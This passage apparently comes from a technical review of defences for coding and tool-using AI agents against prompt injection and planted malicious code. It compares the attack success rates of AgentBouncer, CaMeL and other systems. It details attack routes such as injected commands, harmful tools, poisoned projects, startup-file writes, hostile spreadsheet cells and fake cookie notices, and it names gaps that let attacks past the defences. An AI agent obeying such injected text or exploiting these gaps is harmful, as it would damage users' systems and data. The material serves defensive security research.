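- a tool that did its advertised job and also caused harm
- a harmful script already on the machine, with an instruction to run it
- harmful code in the project that ran when the agent tested or imported it

Without a defence, 338 of the 340 attacks succeeded (99.41%). With AgentBouncer, 36 did (10.59%). When there was no attack, the agent solved 72.94% of its tasks with AgentBouncer and 71.47% without it. AgentBouncer caused 0.25% of benign tool calls to fail and added 47 seconds and $0.0036 per task. The undefended agent took about a minute per task, so someone waiting for an answer would notice the delay.

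Most of the 36 successful attacks made requests that did not look clearly dangerous, such as reading a sensitive file without sending it anywhere. Attacks that wrote malicious code into the shell's startup file succeeded in 5 of 20 cases, because the arbiter can check which file a program is trying to change but not what it will write. Two of the 36 attacks succeeded because of decisions the arbiter had saved. In one, the arbiter had allowed a harmless read and extended the permission to a whole system folder, which also contained the attacker's target.

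These results come from one agent, with GPT-5.6 Luna as both the agent's model and the arbiter. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash filled both roles, 7.65% of attacks succeeded.

Joos and Pradel also removed the arbiter and refused everything the 60 rules did not allow. No attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.24% of its tasks, mainly because it could not change the project's files. This result shows how much AgentBouncer depends on the arbiter, but it applies less to ordinary sandboxes, which usually let an agent write to its project.

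All of the attacks used instructions, tools or code that an attacker had planted, so they did not test AgentBouncer on a legitimate script that mishandles malicious data. Its protection plausibly extends to that case, because an expression from a table cell has to make the same system call to open a file as a planted script does. The closest tests were the 170 attacks that used harmful tools or poisoned projects, of which 12 succeeded. In these attacks, the agent keeps working on the user's task, and the task description contains no harmful request. However, if a legitimate script needs to read many private files, the arbiter may be less able to recognise one more read as an attack.

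### Other defences against the same attacks

The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded by each route and the share of tasks the agent solved when not under attack.

| Defence | Injected command | Harmful tool | Planted script | Poisoned project | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 71.5% |
| AgentSpec | 5.9% | 89.4% | 0% | 20.0% | 63.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 on the prompt | 50.6% | 100% | 87.1% | 98.8% | 75.3% |
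| Llama Guard 4 on each tool call | 0% | 12.9% | 15.3% | 17.6% | 1.2% |
| DRIFT | 34.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67.1% |
| AgentSentinel | 16.5% | 50.6% | 25.9% | 42.4% | 76.5% |
| AgentBouncer | 12.9% | 7.1% | 15.3% | 7.1% | 72.9% |

AgentSpec compares each tool call with fixed rules. It stopped every planted script because one rule refuses any command that runs Python. The same rule would stop the library script, but only by blocking all Python commands. AgentSpec made about a quarter of benign tool calls fail, and it missed most harmful tools because calls to them matched no rule.

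DRIFT, which checks tool calls against a plan, stopped none of the attacks by the last three routes. In the planted-script attacks, it enforced running the script because the injected instruction had made that step part of the plan. Llama Guard 4, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, stopped most attacks when it checked every tool call, but it blocked 71.57% of benign calls, which left the agent almost useless.

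AgentSentinel watches events on the machine, so it can detect harm that the trajectory does not show. It kills the process after an event has happened, which was too late in 24 attacks. Another 37 had a partial effect before it intervened. It also added 4.5 times as much time and 9.6 times as much cost as AgentBouncer.

Joos and Pradel had to adapt AgentSpec and DRIFT to an agent that works mainly through a shell, and both systems might do better in the settings they were designed for. But adapting them would not solve the basic problem with the harmful tools, because a monitor that receives only the call and its normal output has no evidence of the deletion.

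### CaMeL's plan and labels

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, aims to prevent outside text from choosing an agent's actions. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to have one model plan the work and another read untrusted text. Willison (2025) welcomed CaMeL in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection.

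Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, which CaMeL trusts, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. It has not seen any outside text.
2. A special interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools named in it.
3. When the plan needs information from outside text, it calls a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an email address.
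4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, and tracks which values depend on which others.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

A simplified plan for the library table could look like this:

```
page = fetch(address)
counts = ask_quarantined_model("List the library counts as integers", page)
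total = sum(counts)
```

In this plan, the interpreter accepts only integers from the quarantined model, so the text of a hostile cell never reaches a function that could run it. An instruction in the cell could still make the quarantined model report 900 libraries, but it could not add a step to the plan.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's central guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's tool calls must follow a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Outside data may determine which of the plan's branches runs, but it cannot create a new one.

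Policies also protect the arguments of tool calls. In the hotel example, a policy could refuse any search in which the city's name came from a web page. This would stop a malicious name before the framework evaluated it, but it would also block an honest user's search for a hotel near a conference if the city's name came from the conference's web page.

### Flaws inside a tool

Suppose the privileged model instead plans to use a ready-made tool that adds up a column, and the tool evaluates each cell as code. The plan calls the tool the user needs, and the tool returns a number. CaMeL's interpreter does not track data inside the tool, so it cannot detect the evaluation or anything a hostile cell does there. The guarantee covers only which tools run and what they receive, which is why Qu and colleagues give CaMeL no credit for Tool Integrity.

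A policy could block all outside text from reaching the tool. But the policy's author would have to know about the flaw, and the tool would no longer be able to process web pages.

This limit matters most for coding agents, because an ordinary script runs inside a tool such as a shell. If the plan's only step is "run this script", CaMeL can control very little. Joos and Pradel add that a plan fixed in advance works poorly for coding, because an agent has to respond to what it learns, such as a failed test.

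The privileged model can also write a flawed plan. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks. One task is to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. In some runs without policies, the model wrote a plan that read instructions from the file and called whichever tool each instruction named. The plan used only permitted constructs, but it turned outside text into commands, much as an eval function does. Two attacks succeeded this way. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished.

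Garby and colleagues also found errors in how CaMeL assigns the labels its guarantees depend on. When a plan inserts an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, the result can lose its untrusted label. The flawed hotel search inserted a city name into its filter this way. A variable can also keep a "public" label even though its value reveals something about a secret, because the interpreter updates labels only in branches that run. The loop that retries a failed plan also leaks information, because it runs outside the tracking.

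### Later versions and their costs

CaMeL often makes an agent less useful. Tallam and Miller (2025) report in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that an early version completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks, and they estimate that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls. In the later rerun on banking tasks, GPT-5.2 completed 66.7% without policies and 37.5% with them. The rerun used only 16 different tasks, so these figures are imprecise, but a second model showed a similar drop.

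Peters-Gill and colleagues tested systems in which one agent assigns work to others. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points. Many failures occurred because an agent learned only during the task that it needed a step missing from its plan.

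Protecting each agent separately also left a gap, because one agent could put text from a web page into its instructions to another, which then treated the text as a trusted request. Multi-CaMeL closes this gap by sending instructions and outside data separately. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate protection and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted all of these attacks without either protection, so the benefit for that model is a guarantee, which this benchmark could not measure.

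*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that click and type on a screen. The planner cannot see the screen, so its plan has to cover many possible situations. Plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches on AgentDojo. The larger commercial models kept up to 57% of their usual performance when a task counted as solved if any of five plans worked. With one plan, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 28% of the same set of tasks. The system used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A similar defence, Fides, used 29.6 times as many because it called the planner again at every step.

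They also showed that an attacker may only need to control which branch of its plan an agent takes. Their plans included a branch for closing cookie notices, so a fake notice inside an advertisement could make the agent click through to a malicious site while still following its plan.

CaMeLoT, from Nikolaou and colleagues, checks a plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a diagram of possible steps and uses a program called a model checker to test rules on every path. One of its rules for payments is

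$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{call\_send\_money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient\_tainted} \lor \text{amount\_tainted}))$$

Under this rule, a payment must not use a recipient or an amount that came from an untrusted source anywhere on any path through a plan. A developer could write a similar rule to keep page text away from a tool that evaluates expressions. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns the path that broke it, and the model can write a better plan. The method treats loops cautiously, so it can reject safe plans. It also cannot check what happens inside a tool.

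Two other systems rely more on the programming language for protection. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) has agents write code in Scala, and before the code runs, the compiler checks which files and other resources it may use. The check covers the agent's own script as well as its choice of tools. Garby and colleagues designed a small language that labels every value, and gave a computer-checked proof that code in it cannot leak secrets through its outputs, apart from what an attacker could learn from whether a program finishes. With GPT-5.2, their agent completed 75% of the banking tasks. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both by replacing a file that the user had told the agent to follow when making a payment. Developers would have to write or wrap their tools for these languages, whereas AgentBouncer can supervise existing tools.

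### The hostile cell under each defence

If the cell contains the harmless expression 2+2, AgentBouncer would have nothing special to check, because Python can compute 4 without making any new requests to the kernel. In the CaMeL plan shown earlier, the quarantined model would read the cell and return 4. No program would evaluate the text, but the model could get the sum wrong.

Suppose the cell contains code that tries to open a password file and change the total. No experiment has compared the defences on this example, so the results below are inferred from how they work.

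| Defence | Does the cell's code run? | Can it open the password file? | Can the attacker change the total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor of prompts and tool calls | Yes, unless the monitor notices the evaluating call | Yes, if the code runs | Yes |
| AgentBouncer | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| CaMeL, if the plan extracts integers | No | No | Yes, by misleading the quarantined model |
| CaMeL, if the plan calls a tool that evaluates cells | Yes, unless a policy refuses the call | Yes, if the code runs | Yes |

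AgentBouncer does not protect the total, because a script can change a number in its own memory without a system call. CaMeL can label the total as coming from an untrusted page, and a policy could then stop the agent from, for example, using it to make a payment. But the label does not show whether the number is correct.

A developer could run CaMeL's tools under AgentBouncer, so that a flawed tool would still need permission to open the password file. Tallam and Miller similarly argue for using CaMeL with a sandbox, since CaMeL can refuse to send an email based on where the email's contents came from.
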